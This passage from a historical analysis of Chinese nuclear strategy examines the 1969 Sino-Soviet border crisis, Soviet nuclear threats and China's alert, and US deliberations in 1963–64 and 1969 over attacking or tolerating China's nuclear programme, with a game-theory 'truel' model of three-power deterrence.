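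China has also tried to turn the pledge into a treaty. According to Li and Zhao, it first formally proposed mutual no first use among the nuclear powers in January 1994. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the proposal in July 2024. American officials have not taken it up. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's top arms control official, told a Senate committee that the growth of China's arsenal undermined its treaty proposal, according to the Morning Star's *US dismisses Chinese proposal for no-first-use treaty between nuclear-armed states*. Alberque (2025) calls the offer "disingenuous" and a cover for China's nuclear ambitions.

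A larger arsenal does not by itself contradict the pledge, because a state that promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs enough of them for some to survive a first strike. But China has done little to explain the growth. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls China's arms control white paper its most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but finds that it gives only a limited account of the reasons for the build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks China was never likely to disclose more detail.

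Changes in readiness may matter more than the number of warheads. In the white paper, China says it is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", as it did in 2015. Both would help China launch on warning if it chose to. These capabilities would make its missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but would leave its opponents with less practical evidence that it could not attack by surprise.

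## The Soviet nuclear threats of 1969

China's hidden missiles and its no-first-use pledge faced their hardest test in 1969. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border in March, the Soviet Union hinted for months that it might destroy China's nuclear sites. By October China's leaders had fled Beijing and put their missiles on alert. The Soviet Union never attacked, but it got China to negotiate.

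Even if China's nuclear weapons helped prevent a Soviet strike, they may not have protected China from Soviet pressure, and they may have been the reason Moscow considered a strike at all. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) reconstructs the crisis from memoirs, published documents and the work of Chinese and Russian scholars who had special access to archives.

### The fighting on Zhenbao Island

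An 1860 treaty made the Amur and Ussuri rivers part of the border. China held that the line followed the middle of the main channel, while Moscow put it along the Chinese bank, which gave the Soviet Union every island. During talks in 1964, Soviet negotiators accepted the main channel. That would have given China about 400 islands, including Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri that is often under water. The talks collapsed in July, after Mao told Japanese visitors that China had not yet presented its "account" for Vladivostok and other lands it had lost to Russia.

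The Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the Chinese border in 1965 and between 27 and 34 by 1969. In 1967 it began to deploy the Scaleboard there, a mobile missile with a range of 500 miles and a 500-kiloton warhead. China had about 59 divisions in the area, but they were lightly armed and had no motor transport. In August 1968 Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Moscow then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. This claim, known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, made Beijing fear that China might be next.

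During the night before 2 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto Zhenbao and dug in. In the morning another 20 to 30 marched openly across the ice, as patrols from both sides often did. When Soviet border guards came to order them off, the Chinese opened fire. The fighting killed 31 Soviet guards and an unknown number of Chinese.

Each government blamed the other for the clash, and some Western writers accepted the Chinese version for decades. For *Return to Zhenbao Island* (2001), Lyle Goldstein (not Avery Goldstein, who argued that weak nuclear forces can deter) interviewed eleven Russian and seven Chinese specialists. Both groups considered the clash a planned Chinese ambush. The historian Li Danhui told him that Chinese troops had tried at least twice before to provoke such a fight, but the Soviet guards had retreated. The Chinese specialists' view is especially persuasive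 because it contradicted their own government's account.

China's reasons for attacking are less clear. Gerson thinks Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. Lyle Goldstein doubts that the invasion of Czechoslovakia explains much, because Moscow had been intervening in Eastern Europe since the start of the Cold War. Theatrum Belli's *Le conflit sino-soviétique de 1969*, a French study, attributes the ambush mainly to Chinese domestic politics. Gerson replies that a foreign crisis would have been more useful to Mao a few years earlier, when he feared losing control of the Cultural Revolution.

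Gerson finds no sign that nuclear weapons made China either bolder or more cautious in deciding to attack. China's experience with earlier border probes may have mattered more. The CIA's April 1970 study *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* notes that these probes had been too small to provoke a large Soviet counterattack, and that until 1969 the Chinese seemed to expect Moscow to go on tolerating them.

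On 15 March the two armies fought over the island again, for nine hours. China sent about 2,000 men. The Soviet side used at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles, fired some 10,000 artillery rounds, and used the Grad, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, in battle for the first time. Most scholars think the Soviet Union started this second battle in retaliation. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, a 1972 article by Thomas Robinson, agrees but dates it to 14 March. Moscow then kept its nuclear missile forces in the Far East on alert until 20 March. If Mao had meant to frighten the Soviet Union into leaving China alone, he had badly miscalculated.

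### How the threats became believable

Soviet leaders left threats of nuclear war to newspapers and radio stations rather than making them in their own words. On the day of the second battle, Soviet radio reminded Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads almost any distance. It also falsely claimed that China had no nuclear missiles, though China had fired a DF-2 with a live warhead in 1966. When reporters asked about the threats, Moscow called them a "provocative false rumor". It kept making such threats and denying them for the rest of the crisis.

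At first the threats had little effect in Beijing. On 3 April Zhou Enlai told Mao that the Soviet Union was putting on "an empty show of strength". As late as 11 July, four Chinese marshals whom the leadership had consulted reported that a major Soviet attack was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The pressure increased over the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved from the west to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. In August Moscow revealed that its new commander in the Far East was Vladimir Tolubko, a former deputy commander of the Soviet nuclear missile forces. On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, the region that contains China's nuclear test site. Chinese leaders could explain the battle of 15 March as revenge for China's earlier ambush, but they had no such explanation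 for Tielieketi. The attack surprised Mao and made him reconsider the chance of a major war.

The Soviet Union was also asking foreigners how they would react if it attacked China. It approached the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official "point blank" what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. The official replied only that the United States would be concerned and would want to stay out of it. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out communist governments in Eastern Europe about such an attack, but he didn't mention the approach to the United States.

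Gerson thinks the news of these soundings did more than anything else to convince Beijing that the threat was serious. A government can easily broadcast empty threats, but it is less likely to discuss a particular attack with other governments unless it might carry it out. Gerson points out that on 27 August China set up a group under Zhou to prepare to move people and industry out of the cities. The next day it ordered a general mobilisation in the border provinces.

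The dates do not fit this argument very well. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in summer, and the earliest newspaper report that Gerson cites appeared on 28 August. Chinese leaders therefore probably issued the first order before they could have heard what Helms said. They also already knew something about the soundings, because a Chinese statement of 26 June had mentioned an American newspaper report about them. Helms's remarks probably strengthened a fear that the killings of 13 August had already created.

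### The war scare and the nuclear alert

On 6 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was in Hanoi for the funeral of the Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. He asked the Vietnamese to pass on a proposal to meet the Chinese. Mao took four days to agree. Many Chinese leaders then worried that Kosygin's plane would be full of commandos, a trick the Soviet Union had used in Czechoslovakia the year before, and Mao moved troops to Beijing airport.

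Zhou met Kosygin at the airport on 11 September and asked about the rumours of an attack. He said that Moscow must know what China's nuclear weapons could do. Gerson interprets this as an attempt to persuade Kosygin that China had too few weapons to be worth attacking. Zhou also warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end".

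The meeting calmed Beijing for only a few days. Politburo members studied the minutes and noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior officials had greeted him on his return to the Soviet Union, and concluded that he might not have been speaking for his government. On 16 September, a London newspaper published an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with close ties to the KGB. He wrote that the Soviet Union had its nuclear weapons aimed at China's nuclear facilities, and that the world would learn of an attack on the Lop Nor test site only afterwards. China responded by moving elite units north and starting a crash programme to build air-raid shelters.

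On 23 September China carried out its first underground nuclear test, and six days later it tested a thermonuclear device. Some scholars think the two tests were a warning to Moscow. Gerson is sceptical because China had publicised its earlier tests but did not announce these until October. The delay doesn't rule out a warning, because Soviet instruments could probably have detected the tests anyway. But it suggests that Chinese leaders were wary of provoking Moscow with weapons they did not trust to protect them.

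Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day. The army put obstacles on runways around Beijing and armed airport workers. Lin proposed draining a reservoir in case Soviet bombs burst its dam, but Zhou objected that the water would flood dozens of communities downstream.

When no attack came on 1 October, China's leaders became more anxious and decided that the attack would come when the Soviet negotiators arrived for talks opening on 20 October. They feared that the delegation's plane might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan, in central China, and Lin for Suzhou, in the east. Senior military officials and other leaders went to hardened command posts west of Beijing.

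On 18 October Lin ordered the Second Artillery, China's missile force, to prepare to launch. He had not obtained Mao's approval for the alert, although he insisted that only Mao could approve a launch. According to Gerson, this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. The order included the DF-3, so Lin, the defence minister, apparently did not know that the missile was not yet operational. The Soviet plane landed without incident, and the talks opened on 20 October.

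The alert may have been the most dangerous moment of the crisis. If Soviet intelligence had seen the missile crews preparing, Moscow might have concluded that China was about to fire, and might have attacked first. A Soviet commander with only minutes or hours to decide would have taken little reassurance from China's no-first-use pledge.

### Whether Moscow compelled China to negotiate

Gerson calls 1969 a rare case of successful nuclear compellence. Moscow had wanted border talks since March, but Beijing refused until it believed the nuclear threats. The CIA reached the same conclusion at the time.

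| Date in 1969 | What Moscow proposed | How Beijing responded |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | A telephone call between Kosygin and Mao | The operator refused to connect a "revisionist element" |
| 29 March | Resuming the border talks of 1964 | No reply |
| 11 April | Border talks starting on 15 April | A promise to reply later, with advice to "calm down a little" |
| 26 April | A meeting of the joint commission on river navigation | Accepted on 11 May |
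| 13 June | Border talks within two to three months | No agreement |
| 6 September | A meeting with Kosygin | Accepted on 10 September |
| 26 September | Formal border talks in early October | Accepted, for 20 October |

The sequence supports Gerson, but China was less opposed to talks than it seemed. On 22 March, long before Beijing took the nuclear threats seriously, Mao told Zhou to "immediately prepare to hold diplomatic negotiations". Gerson himself suggests that China's leaders were busy in April with the Communist Party's first congress since 1956, and that tension with Moscow was useful to them at home. On 24 May China said it was ready to negotiate if Moscow first admitted that tsarist Russia had imposed the border treaties on China. This was hardly a serious offer, because Moscow had refused to admit this in 1964, but it gave China a way to start talks without appearing to reverse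 its policy.

We also cannot separate the effect of the nuclear threats from that of the conventional ones. By September the Soviet Union had roughly doubled its divisions on the border since 1965 and had just killed 38 Chinese soldiers in a region where Beijing considered itself especially vulnerable. Those pressures might have led China to negotiate even without any talk of attacking its nuclear sites. But Chinese leaders left their capital because they feared a nuclear attack, so the nuclear threats probably at least hastened the decision to talk.

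Moscow gained little from its threats beyond talks. A demand for talks is among the easiest to accept, because the other side can attend without conceding anything. The two governments took several decades to reach a final border agreement. Chinese officials complained that a Soviet atomic bomb hung "above the negotiating table", but this complaint does not show that they made any concessions.

China's nuclear weapons did not protect it from coercion. They did not stop Moscow from making nuclear threats or give Chinese leaders the confidence to ignore them. Wu uses the Soviet threats to show that an attacker's doubt can be too small to deter, but this goes a little too far. The threats don't show that Moscow was willing to attack, because a government may bluff against a country it would never dare to strike.

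### Whether Moscow meant to strike

The evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike is poor. The most vivid account comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official who later defected to the United States. He wrote in his memoirs that after the ambush of 2 March the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons without restriction to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". In Shevchenko's account, Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, thought that would mean world war. Ogarkov also opposed a smaller strike, because he believed a few bombs could not destroy a country as large as China, and China would go on fighting.

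Gerson accepts that Soviet planners probably considered a nuclear strike as one of many options, but he finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated carrying it out. He thinks Moscow used the threats and soundings to push China into talks, and American intelligence analysts agreed in a 1971 estimate. There is somewhat more evidence that Moscow considered bombing China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons, which the CIA considered the most attractive Soviet military option.

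Others take the danger more seriously. According to Moyar's review of his book on preventive attacks, Lyle Goldstein argues that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear installations. Theatrum Belli goes further, concluding from archives opened since 1991 that there was a real risk of limited Soviet nuclear strikes.

Some Soviet behaviour fits these darker readings. In April Kosygin's son-in-law and another Soviet official said in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, even if that meant using nuclear weapons. In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, as air forces often do to prepare their aircraft for an attack.

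It is hard to tell whether the Soviet Union was preparing a strike or bluffing, because a government would do many of the same things in either case, including moving bombers, rehearsing the attack and asking other countries how they would react. Soviet denials don't help, because Moscow would have denied planning an attack either way. Records of the Politburo's decisions and its orders to the air force and missile troops could settle the matter, but the central archives in Moscow and Beijing were still difficult to access when Gerson was writing.

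On the available evidence, the Soviet Union was most likely using threats to get China to negotiate, while keeping an attack in reserve in case the threats failed. If so, Soviet leaders may never have decided to attack, and China may have had no attack to deter. But they might have attacked if China had kept refusing to talk or had attacked again on the border, so it still matters how much harm they thought a strike would bring on the Soviet Union.

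### People's war and the fear of nuclear retaliation

The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers. From north-eastern China, a DF-2 could have hit Vladivostok or Khabarovsk, but not Moscow. Mao considered this arsenal weak. In November 1968 he told E. F. Hill, an Australian communist leader, that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power and would have to use conventional weapons if it fought. The four marshals gave the leadership a similar assessment in private in September 1969, reporting that China's nuclear forces were still being developed.

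China therefore threatened to answer a nuclear strike with people's war. Official statements warned that Soviet invaders would be "drowned in the sea of people's war". On 7 October the government declared that even a raid on China's "strategic sites" would be war, and that 700 million Chinese would rise up in resistance. The marshals had explained in July that they expected the Soviet Union to want a quick victory, and that China would deny it one by turning the fighting into a long ground war.

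This was NATO's policy in reverse. It also avoided the main weakness of China's nuclear force. A surprise attack might destroy ten missiles, but not an army and a population spread across the country. The threat was fairly believable because China had fought a long war against the United States in Korea. China could also carry it out without breaking its no-first-use pledge.

According to Gerson, most Soviet military specialists did not fear Chinese nuclear retaliation, because they thought the arsenal was too small and vulnerable to survive a first strike. They worried much more about the Chinese army, which could threaten Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and Blagoveshchensk, and cut the Trans-Siberian Railway where it runs close to the border. Shevchenko said the Politburo was terrified by a "nightmare vision of invasion by millions of Chinese".

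Later Soviet spending is better evidence of this fear than a defector's memoirs. Lyle Goldstein notes that between 1974 and 1990 the Soviet Union built a second railway to the Pacific, 3,843 kilometres long and much farther north, as a wartime alternative to the Trans-Siberian. He also cites an estimate that the Far East came to absorb at least a third of Soviet military assets. China's ten inaccurate missiles do not explain why Moscow built a railway through empty forest and mountains. Most of this spending came after 1969, however, so it is only indirect evidence of what Soviet leaders thought during the crisis.

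People's war had weaknesses as a deterrent. It would have worked best against an invader. If Soviet aircraft had bombed the nuclear sites without sending in troops, China would have had to attack Soviet territory with soldiers who had few tanks and no trucks to move them. The fear of fighting millions of Chinese made a small strike look unwise, but it could also have made a very large nuclear strike more likely. Some officials in Moscow argued that only nuclear weapons could stop a mass invasion, and some suggested laying nuclear mines along the border.

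Lyle Goldstein gives people's war nearly all the credit for deterring Moscow. In Moyar's summary, Goldstein argues that Moscow backed off only because it feared a prolonged ground war with China. Gerson cites Goldstein's 2003 article *Do Nascent WMD Arsenals Deter?* (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction) when describing both China's reliance on its army and the Soviet specialists' low opinion of its arsenal. Gerson's view is similar, but he is not convinced that Moscow had planned a strike for people's war to prevent.

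Avery Goldstein's argument about an attacker's doubt implies that China's bombs played a larger part in deterring the Soviet Union. In August 1969 the State Department doubted that the Soviet Union would attempt a disarming strike, partly because it could not be certain of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. The CIA saw the same uncertainty in a conventional attack. The formula used earlier gives a rough idea of the risk. If China had nine missiles, the Soviet Union had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, and each survivor had a 60 percent chance of reaching its target, the chance of at least one hitting a Soviet city would have been 43 percent. If the Soviet Union had a 99 percent chance of destroying each missile, the risk would have been 5 percent.

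But these were American opinions about how Moscow ought to reason. The State Department also expected the risk of a long war to hold the Soviet Union back, so we can't tell from its assessment which fear mattered more. Avery Goldstein does not attribute China's deterrence to nuclear weapons alone. Gerson cites his book to support the view that Beijing doubted its nuclear deterrent and relied on conventional forces.

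China's bombs may have added to Soviet caution, but they were probably not the main reason for it. The evidence that Moscow feared a ground war is better than the evidence that it feared nuclear retaliation, because more of it comes from Soviet sources. Wu also dates foreign belief in China's ability to retaliate to about 1974, five years after the crisis.

### Whether the bomb invited attack

The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites above all. Soviet bombers practised attacking them in June, Davydov asked about them in August, and Louis named Lop Nor in September. Burr (2001), introducing a collection of American documents on the crisis, describes Moscow as worried about China's nuclear potential. The marshals shared this view and feared a preventive attack. They wrote in September that some "adventurers" in Moscow wanted to remove a "mortal danger" by attacking while China was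 still developing its nuclear weapons.

Lyle Goldstein argues more generally in his book that a weaker state's weapons programme can itself create tension with a stronger rival. Moyar thinks the American case is weak evidence for this, because the United States and China quarrelled mainly over China's support for communist movements in Asia. A similar objection applies to 1969. The Soviet Union and China had fallen out over ideology, status and territory years before China had a bomb, and the shooting began with an ambush on an island of no military value. Even if China had had no nuclear sites, Moscow could have threatened its cities or army.

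China's bomb may still have made the quarrel more dangerous by changing how Moscow saw it. The Russian scholar Viktor Gobarev thinks China attacked because it expected its nuclear weapons to prevent Soviet retaliation. Gerson finds no evidence that Mao reasoned this way, but he thinks Soviet leaders may have believed that Mao did, because they were shocked that a much weaker country had attacked them. If so, the border ambush would have looked to them like the first move of a government that thought its new weapons made it safe, and they would have had more reason to destroy those weapons before China had many.

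Gerson concludes that a new nuclear state may go through a "learning period" in which its weapons protect it less than they will later. This period was also dangerous for China because its opponents could foresee a stronger arsenal. In 1969 the Soviet Union had little to fear from ten DF-2s, but it could expect China to have longer-range missiles within a few years, and the weapons China already had were too weak to protect those it was still building.

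## How the third power affected China's safety

Moscow's fear of a long ground war and its doubts about a disarming strike help explain why it did not attack China in 1969, but any government thinking of attacking China also had to consider what the other superpower would do. In 1963 Washington asked Moscow about acting together against China's nuclear programme, and in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if Moscow attacked the programme, but neither government got the other's support.

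### A duel with three players

A puzzle from game theory, the *three-way duel* or *truel*, shows how a country could be safer with two strong enemies than with one. Three players take turns shooting, from weakest to strongest, until only one is alive. The weakest hits its target one-third of the time, the middle player two-thirds of the time, and the strongest every time. They all know these odds and want only to survive.

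The weakest player does best by missing on purpose. If it killed either rival, the other would shoot at it next, and the strongest would be certain to kill it. If it misses, the middle player has to fire at the strongest, who would otherwise kill the middle player as the more dangerous rival.

Two-thirds of the time the middle player hits, and the weakest then has the first shot in a duel between the two of them. Call its chance of winning that duel *p*. It wins at once with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 both miss and the duel starts again, so *p* = 1/3 + (2/9)*p*, which gives *p* = 3/7. If the middle player misses, the strongest kills it, and the weakest has a single shot, with a 1/3 chance of hitting, before it is killed too. Its overall chance of surviving is:

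2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 percent

| Weakest player's first shot | Weakest survives | Middle player survives | Strongest survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 40% (25/63) | 38% (24/63) | 22% (14/63) |
| Aims at the strongest | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| Aims at the middle player | 26% | 25% | 48% |

The player with the worst aim therefore has the best chance of surviving. But having a second strong opponent helps it only a little. If it shot first in a two-player duel, it would survive 33 percent of the time against the strongest player and 43 percent of the time against the middle player. The second figure is slightly higher than its chance in the three-way duel.

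China's small arsenal and its no-first-use pledge were a little like missing on purpose, but its 1969 ambush of Soviet border guards was an exception. In other ways the duel is a poor model of the Cold War. A dead player can't shoot back, but each superpower could have retaliated after an attack by the other. This gave them good reason not to fight each other, and neither had to defeat the other before turning on China. The players must also keep shooting until one is left, whereas states can stop or make peace. Finally, the players' aim never improves, but both superpowers expected China's arsenal to grow, which gave them a reason to attack early.

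The most important assumption is that the two strong players never combine. If they agree to kill the weakest before fighting each other, the weakest is certain to die if it misses on purpose. Its best option is to fire at the strongest, which it hits one-third of the time. If it hits, it must then survive a duel in which the middle player shoots first, and it does so one-seventh of the time. Its chance of survival falls from 40 percent to 1/21, or just under 5 percent. In 1963 President Kennedy was trying to arrange this kind of combination against China.

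### Kennedy's search for a Soviet partner

Kennedy was more alarmed by China's nuclear programme than many of his officials were. His adviser Walt Rostow recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified documents that the Pentagon drew up plans for air attacks, and that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, approached the Soviet ambassador about China. The documents disprove Bundy's later claim that the discussions of an attack were "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

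On 22 January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban treaty with Moscow was to halt or delay China's bomb. The next day Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to Kennedy that the two superpowers together could force China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

The Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, how to make China accept a test ban. Their reply in April listed several violent options:

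- sabotage or an invasion by the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan
- a naval blockade
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border
- conventional bombing of the nuclear sites
- a tactical nuclear weapon against one selected target

General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the open use of force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate, the war might spread, and China might not keep to a treaty it signed under pressure. But he thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between "escalation and quick acquiescence". Burr and Richelson (2001) point out in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that the chiefs underestimated the Sino-Soviet split, because they still believed Moscow had more influence over Beijing than Washington did.

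Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch on 17 May. Dobrynin would not discuss China and complained instead about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say in the use of nuclear weapons. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, wrote a paper proposing a series of joint steps against China, ending in American and Soviet air strikes. He argued that Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the NATO force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the force, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the European allies were too deeply involved.

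At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the two countries could handle China together, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". The government cut this remark from the published record and released it only much later. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reasonably questions whether anyone could have passed off bombing sites deep inside China as an accident.

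Harriman reached Moscow on 14 July to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said he could not isolate China while France was also refusing to join the test ban, and denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union. He predicted that the bomb would make China "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Harriman secured a test ban treaty but no agreement on China.

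Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not risk discussing an attack on another communist country. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and if such a discussion had leaked, it would have damaged Soviet standing with communist parties everywhere. This is a convincing inference, and it means Moscow was protecting its own reputation and may not have particularly wanted to keep China strong.

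In a paper dated October 1963, State Department experts on the Soviet Union argued against working with Moscow, because a small Chinese force might help deter Soviet military pressure without threatening the United States. By this reasoning, a third power would protect a weaker state. Burr and Richelson found that the argument appealed to some of the department's China specialists but could not tell whether it influenced anyone else.

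### Why the United States did not attack alone

American planning continued after Khrushchev's refusal. On 31 July 1963, days after his talks with Harriman, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. They finished it in December, but it required many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader and head of its security services, visited Washington in September and offered to send commandos if the Americans supplied transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to the suspected reactor at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the raid feasible. The two governments agreed to set up a joint planning group, whose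 records are still unavailable.

Robert Johnson of the State Department did most to challenge the belief that such an attack was necessary. In a study finished in October 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states". American weapons could reach China, but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China would have to fear an American attack on its nuclear forces if it committed major aggression. He thought China would use nuclear weapons first only if the mainland were under serious attack. To prevent China from gaining politically, he recommended reassuring its neighbours and keeping enough conventional forces in Asia to respond quickly. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, told him that if Johnson was right, the United States had less reason to attack.

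In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on how an attack might be carried out. He considered four methods:

| Method | Johnson's objection |
|---|---|
| American air attack | Needed too many flights to destroy the sites completely |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan could not do it alone, and Washington could not hide its help |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | No suitable agents were available |
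| A 100-man sabotage team dropped from Taiwan | Could badly damage a site but not destroy it |

Johnson thought an attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But he thought even a successful attack would delay China by only four or five years, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. An attack would be easier to justify if China had openly intervened in a war in Laos or Vietnam. Even then, Beijing or Moscow might mistake American bombers deep inside China for the start of a much bigger war.

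Despite its title, The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) suggests only that Johnson's papers may have contributed to the decision not to attack. This caution seems fair. Rusk liked the first study and sent President Lyndon Johnson a short summary of the department's thinking in the spring of 1964, but there is no evidence that the president read the long study of a possible attack. Bundy thought another summary played down the danger too much.

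On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone agreed that letting China test a bomb would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking China's nuclear sites only if the United States and China were already fighting. But they also wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning to China, or even "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action". The president approved all this the same day.

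Also on 15 September, Khrushchev warned that the Soviet Union would defend its borders with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation", which Burr and Richelson describe as its first nuclear threat against China. This may have encouraged Bundy, but on 25 September Dobrynin told him that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower and that he took it for granted that China would have them. China tested its bomb three weeks later.

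Burr and Richelson conclude that this answer "effectively settled" the argument over attacking. It settled the question of a joint attack, but the president had rejected a unilateral American attack ten days earlier for other reasons. He was running for election as the candidate of peace, and he feared a wider war with China over Vietnam. Soviet cooperation would have weakened some of the arguments against attacking by lowering the risk of a larger war, but it would not have made up for poor intelligence or stopped China from rebuilding.

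American officials continued to discuss attacking China's nuclear forces after its nuclear test. In November 1964 McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. In 1965 Navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. They feared a *catalytic war*, in which China would fire missiles at the United States from a submarine and make the attack look Soviet, so that the superpowers would fight each other. In the three-way duel, this would be the weakest player tricking the two stronger players into shooting at each other. China was far from being able to do this, and did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

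### Washington's answer in 1969

By 1969 the two superpowers had switched roles. As Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border, Moscow raised the idea of destroying China's nuclear sites. On 18 August the Soviet diplomat Boris Davydov asked William Stearman, a State Department specialist on Vietnam, how Washington would react. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) identifies Davydov as an officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Three days later the department asked a number of embassies to listen for similar questions, telling them that intelligence analysts saw "at least some chance" that Moscow was preparing to act.

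Kissinger had already asked, in *National Security Study Memorandum 63*, for a paper by 15 August on American options if China and the Soviet Union fought. Two days before Davydov's question, Allen Whiting, by then a professor, sent Kissinger a report warning that the Soviet build-up pointed to an early attack. Whiting wanted the United States to discourage a wider war, assure China that it was not conspiring with Moscow, and use the crisis to approach Beijing. His advice led Kissinger to assign secret planning for a Sino-Soviet war to the Washington Special Actions Group, a committee of senior officials that dealt with crises.

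US advisers disagreed about whether a Sino-Soviet war would be bad for the United States. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote in a memo on 28 August that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might be a "solution" to the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger praised the memo as first-rate. The next day a group of academic consultants told the State Department that a Soviet attack would inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen Mao, and that even a non-nuclear strike would be very destabilising in Asia and Europe. They advised the government to "avoid any whiff of collusion" with Moscow.

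A government paper in the State Department collection *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII* set out the case for neutrality in a war between China and the Soviet Union. It accepted that a conventional war limited to the two countries might help the United States, because both would have less strength to oppose it elsewhere and might cut their aid to North Vietnam. But the war could spread or turn nuclear, and a Soviet victory would make the Soviet Union more powerful in Asia and harder to deal with. If Washington stayed neutral, each side might make concessions to keep it from helping the other. The paper concluded that the United States should try to prevent a major war, although it had "little ability to influence directly" either government.

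Officials also disagreed about how seriously to take Davydov. On 10 September Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that the question was a "curiosity" and that the chance of a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites was less than even. Two of Kissinger's staff worried that Moscow might think Washington would quietly accept an attack, and Kissinger agreed, writing that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". On 29 September he asked Nixon to approve instructions telling American diplomats to deplore reports of a planned Soviet strike. Nixon initialled the request, but Burr could not establish whether the instructions went out.

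The United States stayed neutral but favoured China. On a trip to Asia in the summer of 1969, Nixon asked the leader of Pakistan to pass a friendly message to Beijing. In October Kissinger used the same channel to tell China that the United States was withdrawing its destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait. China later released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters, and Kissinger learned in December that the release was a direct response. Kissinger later wrote in his memoirs that a Soviet invasion of China would have created "a momentum of irresistible ruthlessness" (quoted in Far Outliers, *Interpreting Sino-Soviet Border Clashes, 1969*, 2010). Memoirs make policy look more deliberate than it was, however, and the historian Lorenz Lüthi argues that none of the three governments had a planned strategy towards the others in 1969.

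This policy did little to protect China when it was most afraid. China agreed on 10 September to meet Kosygin, a month before the message about the destroyers. The CIA director's disclosure of the Soviet soundings in August probably affected the crisis more than any other American action. If Gerson is right about its effect on Beijing, Washington unintentionally helped Moscow frighten China into negotiating.

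### Whether Nixon threatened nuclear retaliation

The Chinese writer Liu Chenshan later claimed that Nixon had stopped a Soviet nuclear attack on China by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. National Review suggested that Davydov's question might support this claim. The question does support the idea that Moscow was interested in how the United States would react. But Stearman made no threat, and the question is not evidence of what Nixon said to Moscow.

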